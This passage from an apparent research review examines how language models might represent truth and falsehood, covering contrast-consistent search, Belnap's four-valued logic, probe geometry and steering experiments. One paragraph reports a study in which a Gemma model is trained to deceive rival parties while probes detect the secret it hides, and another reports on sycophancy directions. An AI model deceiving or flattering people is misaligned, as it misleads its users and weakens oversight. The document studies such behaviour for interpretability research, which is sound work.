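| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels | 0.75 | 0.79 |
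| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did in later layers. This counts in CCS's favour but doesn't contradict Farquhar and colleagues' results, because a probe trained only on Alice's prompts has no second character in its training data.

CCS is attractive mainly because it can be trained on questions nobody can label, but it did worst on those questions. The mixture of names may have acted as a distraction, as "Banana" and "Shed" did. Varied wording had a similar effect. The share of the gap that CCS closed on Mistral-7B fell from 0.67 to −0.01 when the training data included at least ten prompt formats. It recovered to 0.52 when every prompt ended with the same question.

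### Comparing a statement with its actual negation

CCS usually compares "Yes" with "No" after the same question. This says little about whether "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" get complementary scores. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) address the second comparison in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, a paper at the AAAI conference. They add "Yes" and "No" to both a statement A and an opposing statement B, which gives four scores, and compute two measures:

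- Polar consistency is the average squared gap between scores that should match, such as "A. Yes" and "B. No". It becomes negative if "Yes" and "No" favour different statements. Values near 0 are best.
- The contradiction index is p(A, yes) · p(B, yes) + p(A, no) · p(B, no). It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

They trained ordinary CCS probes on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, so their method evaluates CCS without repairing its losses. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated the two kinds of statement with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes were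 therefore responding to negation and not just to sentence layout.

The statements, however, were about social groups and sensitive topics, and the labels were "harmful" and "safe" rather than "true" and "false". The measures also treat a lack of information much like perfect consistency, although Sadiekh and colleagues note that scores for contradictory statements can fail to sum to one. If a model had no support for any of the four texts and the probe gave each one 0.1, polar consistency would be 0 and the contradiction index 0.02, both close to ideal.

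### What a low loss shows, and a weaker condition

A low CCS loss shows that some direction gives the two halves of each pair large, roughly opposite scores. That direction may have nothing to do with truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann also found. Even if it predicts the correct answers, the opposite scores could come from a single truth axis or from separate features for truth and falsehood that negation swaps, as in a bilattice.

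Consistency still helps rule out directions. For pairs that differ by a "not", the truth components add up to 2t_P or −2t_P, so a consistent direction must be perpendicular to t_P. Schouten and Bloem extended their method to both kinds of change at once, using statements that place a city in the right or wrong country, each with and without "not". In Llama-2-7B they found three perpendicular directions, which correspond to t_G, t_P and polarity. Probes trained only on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones in this model, so comparing statements with their negations revealed a general truth direction those probes had missed.

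The scores should sum to one if they measure a rational agent's probabilities, even when the statements are about an invented city. Someone who has never heard of Staakess can give a probability of 0.02 to "Staakess is in Marbate" and 0.98 to "Staakess is not in Marbate". On that interpretation, the consistency loss is correct and the confidence loss is a mistake, because it penalises giving a probability of 0.5 to a fair coin landing heads. But a language model's internal states need not obey the laws of probability, and Fry and colleagues' results show that a probe's outputs can be very poor probabilities.

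If the scores instead measure how much support the model has for each statement, there is no reason for them to sum to one when it has no relevant information. Non-contradiction is easier to defend than excluded middle here, and a loss could enforce it alone:

max(0, p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)²

The loss would then be zero for the Staakess scores of 0.2 and 0.1, but still 0.49 for scores of 0.9 and 0.8. This loss is too weak by itself, because a probe that gave 0 to everything would have zero loss. One could also require at least one answer to score highly, but only for questions the model has been shown to be able to answer, for example by testing it on several wordings of each. Checking those answers would need some labels, which CCS was meant to avoid.

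Even non-contradiction, which requires the scores of a statement and its negation to sum to at most one, might be too strict for measures of support. A prompt that contradicts what a model has learned could leave it with strong support for both, and a probe bound by this requirement would hide the conflict. For such cases it would be better to train the probe on single statements, without constraining how the two scores relate, and then measure their sum.

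## Two features, or one axis plus a measure of knowledge?

If a probe can find support for both a statement and its negation, or for neither, the labels "true" and "false" don't cover every result. The logician Nuel Belnap addressed the same problem for databases in the 1970s. His logic gives a precise meaning to separate scores for truth and falsity. It also helps explain why these scores are so hard to distinguish from a truth axis combined with a measure of the model's knowledge.

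### Told true and told false

Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions by reasoning from what various people have told it. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, explain the central idea, which is that affirmations and denials are independent. One person may tell the computer that Riga is in Latvia while another denies it. If nobody has affirmed the claim, it doesn't follow that anybody has denied it. This leaves four possibilities, which one can write as pairs (t, f), with t for affirmation and f for denial:

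| Value | Pair | What people have told the computer |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | Only that the statement is true |
| False | (0, 1) | Only that it is false |
| Both | (1, 1) | That it is true and that it is false |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Nothing |

These values describe the computer's information rather than the world. Riga is in one country even if the computer's value for a claim about its location is "both".

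In classical logic, a single contradiction would make such a computer useless, because a contradiction implies every other statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* calls a logic with this property explosive. The proof is short:

1. Riga is in Latvia. (One person entered this.)
2. Riga is in Latvia or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 1.)
3. Riga is not in Latvia. (Another person entered this.)
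4. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

A paraconsistent logic blocks the proof. In Belnap's logic, an "or" statement counts as affirmed if either part does, and a negation counts as affirmed if someone has denied the original statement. Suppose the Riga claim has the value "both" and the cheese claim has the value "false". Lines 1 to 3 then count as affirmed but line 4 doesn't, so the last step is invalid. That step works only if a denial of the Riga claim rules the claim out, which it doesn't when someone else has affirmed the claim.

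In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a reasoning program on a related logic and used a language model to judge the basic claims. They tested it on 228 statements about the safety of medicines and 712 more that the program inferred from them. The program found 92 contradictions, including some about opioids that it had inferred were non-addictive, and none of the contradictions spread to the rest of the database.

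### Two orderings and a swap

Ginsberg (1986), in *Multi-valued logics*, pointed out that truth values like Belnap's have two natural orderings.

- By truth, (t, f) ranks below (t′, f′) if it has less evidence for the statement and more against it, or is equal on one of the two.
- By information, (t, f) ranks below (t′, f′) if it has less evidence of both kinds, or is equal on one of the two.

"True" is at the top of the truth ordering and "false" at the bottom, with "both" and "neither" in between. In the information ordering, "both" is at the top and "neither" at the bottom. A set of values with two suitable orderings is called a bilattice.

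Negation treats the two orderings differently. It reverses the truth ordering, but Ginsberg argues that it should preserve the information ordering, because someone who knows less about one statement than about another also knows less about its negation. With pairs, a simple swap does both jobs:

¬(t, f) = (f, t)

The swap turns "true" into "false" and leaves "both" and "neither" alone.

*Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science* (Jakl, 2025) describes a theorem that gives pairs a special place among notations for these values. If each ordering's ways of combining values respect the other ordering, the whole bilattice is equivalent to a set of pairs, each with one part for and one part against. Without that condition, the equivalence can fail. Ginsberg also describes a set of seven values that includes "true by default" and "false by default". These can't be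 split into such pairs, because pairing each value on a scale with every value on the same scale gives a square number of pairs, and seven is not a square.

Evidence also comes in degrees. In *Free Quantification in Four-Valued and Fuzzy Bilattice-Valued Logics*, Běhounek, Daňková and Dvořák (2023) let t and f independently take any value from 0 to 1. They treat a statement as partly inconsistent when t + f exceeds 1.

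### Net truth and amount of evidence

The same pair can be described in another way, by its difference and its sum:

net truth: n = t − f

amount of evidence: e = t + f

No information is lost, because t = (e + n)/2 and f = (e − n)/2. This table uses invented numbers to compare the two descriptions.

| Statement | t | f | Net truth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known fact | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
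| A claim about an invented city | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A contested claim | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The invented city and the contested claim have almost the same net truth, but the contested claim has 15 times as much evidence. A probe that measures only net truth would put both near the middle of its scale.

If t + f always equals 1, then n = 2t − 1, so a single axis, n, is enough to determine both t and f. It is also enough if e is fixed at some other value or can always be calculated from n. The single-axis view therefore allows for evidence against a statement, and requires only that this evidence never vary independently of the evidence for it.

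Zero net truth can also mean that a claim is known to have an even chance of being true. For example, the claim that a fair coin will land heads might have the pair (0.5, 0.5). Ginsberg contrasts this case with complete ignorance of the probability and mentions an earlier proposal to represent such values as ranges. When t + f is at most 1, a pair can be read as the range of probabilities from t to 1 − f. The coin claim then has a probability of exactly 0.5, while the invented-city claim could have any probability from 0.05 to 0.95. The contested claim would have a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 0.3, which is impossible, so its evidence is inconsistent, not just incomplete.

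### Why linear probes can't choose

Suppose a model does have separate features for truth and falsity. Let u and v be their directions, and let m be the average activation of statements with no evidence either way. Then

activation = m + t u + f v

Replacing t and f with the expressions above gives

activation = m + n (u − v)/2 + e (u + v)/2

This is the same activation, but it now looks like the product of a truth axis, u − v, and a knowledge axis, u + v. The two pairs of directions span the same plane. Anything that a linear probe can read from one description it can also read from the other, because

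αt + βf = ½(α − β) n + ½(α + β) e

for any weights α and β. A probe with separate detectors for true, false and neither, like Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's, will work equally well in both cases.

This also explains why two apparently different toy models both produced a cosine similarity of −0.8. The model with separate features placed true, false and neither at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The model with a single truth axis placed them at (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Both sets of points form a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, with the neither statements at the right angle. The triangles differ only in size and position, so any method that depends only on their shape gives the same answer for both.

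Angles between the feature directions don't help much either. The dot product of the truth and knowledge axes, before halving, is

(u − v)·(u + v) = |u|² − |v|²

If u and v are equally long and perpendicular, the truth and knowledge axes are also perpendicular. If u and v differ in length, only one of the two pairs can be perpendicular, but a model's features need not be perpendicular.

### What might tell them apart

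The question still has content if it is about which quantities the model computes and uses as units. Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to this, since they describe each activation with as few features as possible. The number of features needed depends on the kind of statement:

| Statement | Separate features (t, f) | Truth and knowledge (n, e) |
|---|---|---|
| Known and true | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
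| Known and false | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Unknown | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Strong evidence both ways | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

Separate truth and falsity features represent a known statement with one active number, whereas an axis plus a measure of knowledge needs two. The reverse is true for conflicts. Sparse autoencoders favor fewer active numbers, so one trained mostly on settled facts would tend to find the separate features, even if the model used an axis and a measure of knowledge.

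The usual design has a further bias. Its features can't be negative, so it has to represent a single axis with two features, one for each end. The separate truth and falsehood detectors that Palit and colleagues found in Gemma could therefore be two ends of one axis. Contested claims would be a better test. The two ends of an axis can't both be active at once, so if a truth feature and a falsehood feature both responded strongly to the same contested claim, that would be evidence for separate features. If neither responded but a third feature did, a truth axis plus a knowledge axis would be the better description.

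Another approach is to test whether a model can lose its encoding of truth or of falsehood while keeping the other. *How a computer might think* (Basu, 2026) describes Thomas Ferguson's work on what happens when Belnap's computer has a fault. The resulting five-valued logic depends on whether the truth and falsity values are stored at one memory address or two. The contents are the same in both cases, but with two addresses, a fault at one could destroy the evidence for a statement and leave the evidence against it intact.

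The equivalent in a language model would be a change that affected one quantity and the behaviour that depends on it, but not the other quantity. With separate features, t might control how readily the model affirms a claim and f how readily it denies one. With one axis plus a measure of knowledge, n would control the verdict and e would control whether the model gives a verdict or answers "I don't know". The known-entity features in *Do I Know This Entity?* partly fit this second arrangement, since strengthening them made a model more likely to invent an answer. But they respond to familiar names, so they are only a rough stand-in for e.

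### A condition on negation that allows for ignorance

Belnap's negation also suggests a test for probes. Write t(φ) and f(φ) for a probe's truth and falsity scores on a statement φ. In Běhounek and colleagues' logic, negation exchanges the two:

t(¬φ) = f(φ)

f(¬φ) = t(φ)

The truth score of "Riga is not in Latvia" should equal the falsity score of "Riga is in Latvia", and vice versa. In the other coordinates, net truth changes sign and the amount of evidence stays the same.

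This condition doesn't assume that t + f = 1. Here is what it predicts for the three invented examples:

| Statement | Scores | Scores of its negation | Sum of the two truth scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known fact | (0.9, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.9) | 0.95 |
| A claim about an invented city | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| A contested claim | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.8) | 1.5 |

The last column equals e, because t(φ) + t(¬φ) = t(φ) + f(φ). Negation consistency is therefore the exchange condition plus the assumption that e = 1. A probe can satisfy the exchange condition exactly and still violate negation consistency if e is not 1. The consistency loss in contrast-consistent search would then penalise the probe for representing ignorance or conflict.

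The test requires truth and falsity detectors trained with a third label. With only two labels, f is 1 − t by construction, so the exchange condition reduces to negation consistency. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets would be a good starting point because they include negated statements and statements labeled neither true nor false.

The test would be too easy on well-known facts, because if both detectors are accurate, t(¬φ) and f(φ) are both high whenever φ is false and both low whenever it is true. Comparing false statements with each other would be more informative, to check whether a weak falsity score for an obscure claim goes with a weak truth score for its negation. The test must also measure accuracy, since a pair of detectors that gave every statement 0.05 would satisfy the condition perfectly. A truth detector that ignored "not" would clearly fail the condition, because it would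 give "Riga is not in Latvia" a truth score of 0.9 when the falsity score of "Riga is in Latvia" is 0.05.

Passing the test would show that the two scores behave like evidence for and against a statement, but not that the model has two features, because swapping t and f is the same as changing the sign of n while keeping e fixed.

### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Allen and colleagues applied the idea of separate scores to models' answers. They took questions with proposed answers from GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual ones. Each test set had 400 items, half with correct answers. They asked each model in one prompt whether it could verify the answer, and in another whether it could refute it. They tested three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a smaller model from each family, using three styles of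 prompt.

| Outcome | GPQA, large models | GPQA, small models | SimpleQA, large models | SimpleQA, small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 21% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| Refuted only | 38% | 31% | 36% | 27% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Neither | 11% | 20% | 11% | 20% |

Models contradicted themselves on about 30% of the items. Allen and colleagues treated "both" and "neither" as abstentions, which left verdicts on 50% to 59% of the items. They measured accuracy with an F1 score that gives equal weight to true and false answers. The models' average score on the items with verdicts was about 0.06 higher than when they had to choose between true and false. For the large models on SimpleQA, it rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

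The comparison favours the new method because its score leaves out the questions it abstained on, while the simple method had to answer every question. Skipping difficult questions raises almost any method's score. A fairer baseline would let the simple method skip the same share of questions, starting with those it was least confident about.

The outcomes also varied widely between model families. On SimpleQA with one style of prompt, the GPT models gave "both" for 59% of the items and "neither" for about 0.1%. The Claude models gave "both" for about 20% and "neither" for about 30%.

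A model with only one axis could produce the same kinds of answer, so they don't show that the models have separate internal scores for truth and falsity. Suppose a one-axis model agrees to verify any claim with a net truth above −0.3 and to refute any claim below 0.3. Claims in between get "both". If it is stricter, and verifies only above 0.3 and refutes only below −0.3, those claims get "neither" instead. The GPT models' answers look like the first, more lenient case. A single fixed pair of cut-offs can't produce "both" for some claims and "neither" for others, as the Claude models did, but the cut-offs could easily differ between the two Claude models or between topics.

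The two prompts also produce different activations. A request to refute a claim may cause the model to generate objections that it otherwise wouldn't, especially when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In that case, the answers show what the model can argue for when asked, rather than what it represented when it first processed the claim.

The answers correspond only loosely to amounts of evidence, as one of Allen and colleagues' examples shows. The model could neither verify nor refute the claim that the discovery of America happened in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered America. Allen and colleagues classify this as incomplete knowledge, but the model evidently had a lot of information about the subject, so a high score for both t and f might describe its state better.

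Their experiment doesn't test the exchange condition either. When a claim is negated, their logic automatically swaps the two members of the pair, so they never have to ask the model about the negation. A simple extension would be to ask the model to verify "The discovery of America did not happen in 1492" and compare the answer with its attempt to refute the original claim.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four OpenAI models for separate truth, indeterminacy and falsity scores between 0 and 1. In 66% of the answers, the three scores added up to more than 1, but that total includes indeterminacy, so it doesn't show whether truth and falsity alone add up to 1. The best example of conflict was the statement that lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong, which had average scores of 0.605 for truth and 0.470 for falsity. Those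 add up to only slightly more than 1, and the conflict is explicit in the statement's wording. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache don't claim to have found anything inside the models.

### Sentences about their own truth

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument uses a sentence stating that the probe will classify it as false. The sentence is true if the probe classifies it as false, and false if the probe classifies it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma also tested such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores on the self-referential sentences followed no clear pattern.

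A graded score solves the simplest version of the liar paradox. "This sentence is not true" must have the same score as its negation, so x = 1 − x and x = 0.5. With a pair of scores for truth and falsehood, (t, f) must equal (f, t). Net truth must then be 0, but the amount of evidence can be anything, so "neither" and "both" are both consistent answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives this sentence as a candidate for being both true and not true. But as Jansma points out, graded scores fail again on a sentence such as "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5", and pairs of scores have the same problem.

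The argument is sound, but it doesn't count against truth directions in particular. It applies to any detector that the language can describe, including a nonlinear one or one with separate truth and falsity scores. It would matter most to someone who wanted a probe to be right about every possible sentence, but most researchers want to know how a model represents claims about cities and medicines, which don't mention the probe.

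### Where the analogy breaks down

Belnap's logic prescribes how a computer should combine what people have told it. A language model is trained to predict text and need not follow these rules. The logic gives an "and" statement the lower of its parts' truth scores and the higher of their falsity scores. If "Riga is in Latvia" has truth and falsity scores of (0.9, 0.05) and a claim about an invented city has (0.05, 0.05), joining them with "and" should give (0.05, 0.05). A model might instead give the whole sentence a high truth score because half of it is familiar. Marks had difficulty getting probes to transfer to "or" statements, which suggests that models may not follow such simple rules for compound sentences.

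The logic allows more than one way to combine conflicting sources. *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* describes a consensus rule, which keeps only what the sources agree on, and a gullible rule, which accepts everything. Suppose a model's training supports a claim with (0.9, 0.05), while its prompt contradicts the claim with (0.05, 0.9). The consensus rule gives (0.05, 0.05) and the gullible rule gives (0.9, 0.9). A model could also use only the prompt's values. So a test that uses prompts to create conflict might miss it even in a model with separate features, because the model may have resolved the conflict before the layer the researcher examines.

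Belnap's sources also report only "true" or "false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, four values are not enough when a source can itself report that a claim is both or neither, and a computer that tracks such reports needs 16. Much of a language model's training text contains such reports, for example that historians disagree about a date or that nobody knows what caused a disease. The model might therefore learn "disputed" as a property of the claim, just as it learns that a claim is about medicine, without storing strong evidence on each side.

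A low value of e can have different causes too. Basu distinguishes what a computer hasn't determined yet from what it can't determine. Halfway through a model's layers, a long sum and a claim about an invented city might both score (0.05, 0.05), but the sum's scores could still change as later layers finish the calculation. Measuring the scores at several layers would help separate the two cases.

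## What steering shows about truth and falsehood

A model could have separate features for truth and falsehood, or a truth axis plus a measure of knowledge. Linear probes can't distinguish these two arrangements, but steering might, because the model could use its activations differently in each.

### What a single axis predicts

Suppose researchers have a direction for "true", u, and another for "false", v, both measured from the average activation of statements that the model has no basis for judging. If truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, with those statements in the middle, then v = −αu for some positive α. Taking the two ends to be equally far from the middle, v = −u, and for any activation x and strength s,

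x + su = x − sv

Adding the true direction and subtracting the false one are then the same operation, so they must have the same effect.

If truth and falsehood are separate features, adding the truth direction u and subtracting the falsehood direction v have different effects. A known falsehood has the evidence pair (0, 1), meaning no evidence for it and strong evidence against it. Adding u gives (1, 1), strong evidence both ways, while subtracting v gives (0, 0), no evidence either way. Researchers have to do both to reach (1, 0), the pair for a known truth.

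Researchers often steer a model with a direction from two-label data, the average representation of true statements minus the average for false ones. If truth and falsehood are separate features with directions u and v, this difference is u − v, so adding it adds truth and removes falsehood at the same time. Adding it therefore turns the model's representation of a false statement into that of a true one whether the model has one axis or two features, and subtracting it does the reverse. If both interventions work, the direction affects the model's answers, but this doesn't show that truth and falsehood are opposites.

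A single axis also suggests that pushes of equal size should work equally well both ways. This prediction is weaker, because it assumes that the rest of the model responds evenly. Suppose a model answers "TRUE" with probability sigmoid(z), where z is 1 for a typical true statement and −3 for a typical false one. A push of 3 has these effects:

| Push | Probability of "TRUE" before | After | Share of the gap covered |
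|---|---|---|---|
| True statement towards false | 0.73 | 0.12 | 90% |
| False statement towards true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 66% |

This model has only one axis, but it leans towards "FALSE", so pushes in that direction look stronger. Other concepts show similar imbalances. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), pushing a model's output towards English worked more often than pushing it away, in all eight English-centred combinations of model and language. A model's default behaviour could also explain this imbalance.

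### Removing a direction and the position of zero

Removing a direction w in the usual way gives every activation a score of zero on w. This removes truth only if a score of zero means there is no truth signal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that there is no good reason to assume this, since typical activations often lie far from zero.

For example, true statements might score 7 on a direction of length 1, and false statements 5. Removing the direction sets both scores to 0, well below 5, so the model may treat everything as false. If true statements scored −5 and false statements −7, removing the direction would make everything look true.

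Marshall and colleagues therefore choose a reference point x₀ and give every activation the same score as that point:

x becomes x − (w·(x − x₀) / |w|²) w

If x₀ is halfway between the true and false averages, every statement in the example gets a score of 6, so a model with a single axis should be equally likely to answer "true" or "false". If removing a truth direction makes the model switch from "true" to "false", one possible reason is that zero happens to lie towards the false end.

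For a model with separate features, the natural reference point is the average representation of statements it can't classify as true or false. Removing u from the representation of a statement it classifies as true then changes (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the model should answer "I don't know." An experiment that allows only "yes" or "no" answers can't detect this.

### Pushes in both directions

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known steering experiment on truth, using LLaMA-2 models from 2023. Each prompt labeled two statements about Spanish words as true or false, added a third statement and ended with "This statement is:". If the third statement was false, they added a probe's direction to the activations around the end of that statement. If it was true, they subtracted the direction. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would raise the probe's score for the average false statement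 to its score for the average true one.

They measured the result with D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements,

effect = (D after the push − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

For true statements, the effect is the drop in D divided by the same gap. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. The table gives some of the results, all for statements about Spanish words.

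| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than", difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
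| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the strongest results, a direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reversed the models' judgements about Spanish. Marks and Tegmark measured an even larger effect, 1.41 from true to false, in an earlier version of the study that used the original LLaMA-13B. Steering moved that model's average answer from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92%.

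However, steering towards false worked better than steering towards true in 19 of 20 cases, across all the directions trained on true and false statements in the two LLaMA-2 models. Separate features could explain this, but we would also expect it from a single axis in a model that leans towards "FALSE". The published effects can't distinguish these explanations. Adarsh and colleagues later steered both ways too, but combined the switches from true to false and from false to true into one percentage.

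A direction can change a model's truth judgements without representing truth, as the last row of the table shows. The direction in that row was trained on likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels. It had a substantial effect, although it classified true and false statements poorly in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it had this effect because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated for the Spanish statements.

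The effect of steering also depends heavily on how the direction is found. In the 13B model, the two directions learned from cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.77, though the probes were about equally accurate. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions in three newer models, from the plain difference of averages to a version corrected for how activations vary among statements with the same label. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the plain difference of averages. Angles between good probes are therefore a poor guide to the effects of steering along them.

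### Correct words against random ones

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steer the model before a statement is complete. They stop at "The city of Riga is in", push the activation at the last token along a direction, and measure the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The random ending is a control, because a push that made all endings less likely would lower both probabilities.

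They push once in each direction. Write C⁺ and R⁺ for the changes in the log-probability of the correct and random endings when they add the direction, and C⁻ and R⁻ for the changes when they subtract it. Their regression then estimates

β = (C⁺ − R⁺) − (C⁻ − R⁻)

and they report |β| / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. These are the averages over 16 models and three datasets, at the strongest push:

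| Direction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Is-true direction from sAwMIL, their three-label probe | 0.439 |
| Direction from TTPD, the detector of Bürger and colleagues | 0.411 |
| Difference of averages | 0.155 |

The first two directions did almost equally well, so the third label gave little advantage here. The low score for the difference of averages seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's results, possibly because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's version of the probe corrects for variation. If they steered with the corrected direction, Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest the effect would be weak.

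This measure can't test whether truth and falsehood are opposites, because it combines the two pushes into one number. Three imaginary models show the problem:

| Model | C⁺ − R⁺ | C⁻ − R⁻ | β | \|β\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pushes work equally well | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only adding works | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both pushes work backwards | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The main comparison also steers only with is-true directions. Subtracting the is-false direction and comparing the effect would be the obvious next experiment.

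The results are also harder to interpret because the steering is applied to unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", which the paper acknowledges have no truth value yet. The experiment shows that the direction can make a correct ending more likely than a random one, which is different from changing how the model judges a finished statement.

### Five directions that flip the answer

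*From Directions to Cones* looks for directions by steering instead of by training a probe. The researchers asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, and ruled out every other answer. They then searched for directions that met three conditions:

- Adding the direction to a false statement makes the model answer "Yes".
- Removing it from a true statement makes the model answer "No".
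- Removing it barely changes the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

The researchers searched for sets of up to five perpendicular directions and tested 64 random mixtures with no negative weights from each set. The table gives the average percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
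| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, almost every mixture worked, even with five directions. The researchers conclude that truth behaviour depends on a space of several dimensions.

A simpler explanation is that the search found directions that make the model say yes. Such a direction would meet all three conditions. Adding it would change the answer to a false statement from "No" to "Yes", removing it would change the answer to a true one from "Yes" to "No", and it would hardly affect unrelated instructions, since few of them call for a yes-or-no answer. Results were similar when the allowed answers were "true" and "false", and when any answer was allowed, the models sometimes responded "Sí" or "Nein". So the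 directions aren't tied to one English word, but they could still represent agreement rather than truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the same kind of confusion in probes. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the secret number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't learn which of the two it is meant to detect. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

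Researchers could use steering to distinguish truth from agreement by sometimes asking the model "Is this statement false?" If a direction represents truth, adding it to the model's activations on a false statement should make the model answer "No", whereas a direction for agreement would make it answer "Yes".

Even if all five directions affect truth judgements, the model could still have a single truth axis, just as five perpendicular probes can all detect a single difference between true and false statements. If later layers judge a statement by the sum of five numbers in its activation, raising any one of them makes a "true" verdict more likely, and so does raising several of them together, by any amounts.

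Removal is harder to explain this way, because removing one of five equal contributions should weaken the verdict without reversing it. But the researchers removed each direction by setting the activations' component along it to zero. If that component is typically large, removing it also shifts every activation by a large amount, and the search tends to select directions for which this shift produces "No".

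The researchers also found that, in each set, only one direction overlapped with the difference of averages, with cosine similarities of up to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B. The others had cosines smaller than 0.00000001. They take this as evidence of further structure in how the model represents truth. But two random directions in thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.01 or 0.02. The much smaller values here suggest that the search procedure made the other directions perpendicular to the difference of averages. If so, these values are not evidence about how the model represents truth.

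### Suppressing wrong answers

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the directions they had isolated by removing truth signals in stages. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

On average, steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly reinforced what the model would have answered anyway.

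They suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, whereas the test covers only facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) provides some support for separating factual truth from sycophancy. In Gemma-3, steering towards truthfulness improved accuracy but did little to stop the model from changing its answer to agree with a user. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction reduced those changes, with little effect on accuracy. These results support the view that different kinds of truthful behaviour depend on different directions, but they don't show whether truth and falsehood are opposites within any one direction.

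Ying and colleagues found that the effective domain-specific directions lowered the probability of wrong answers without changing the probability of correct answers. We would expect this if the directions acted on a falsehood feature separate from truth.

A single axis can produce much the same pattern, though. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.001, and a push multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 1.05 and divides the odds of the wrong answer by 1.05. The log-probability of the correct answer rises by only 0.005, because its probability is already close to 1, while that of the wrong answer falls by 0.049. Nearly all of the measured effect comes from the wrong answer, even though the push changes both odds by the same factor.

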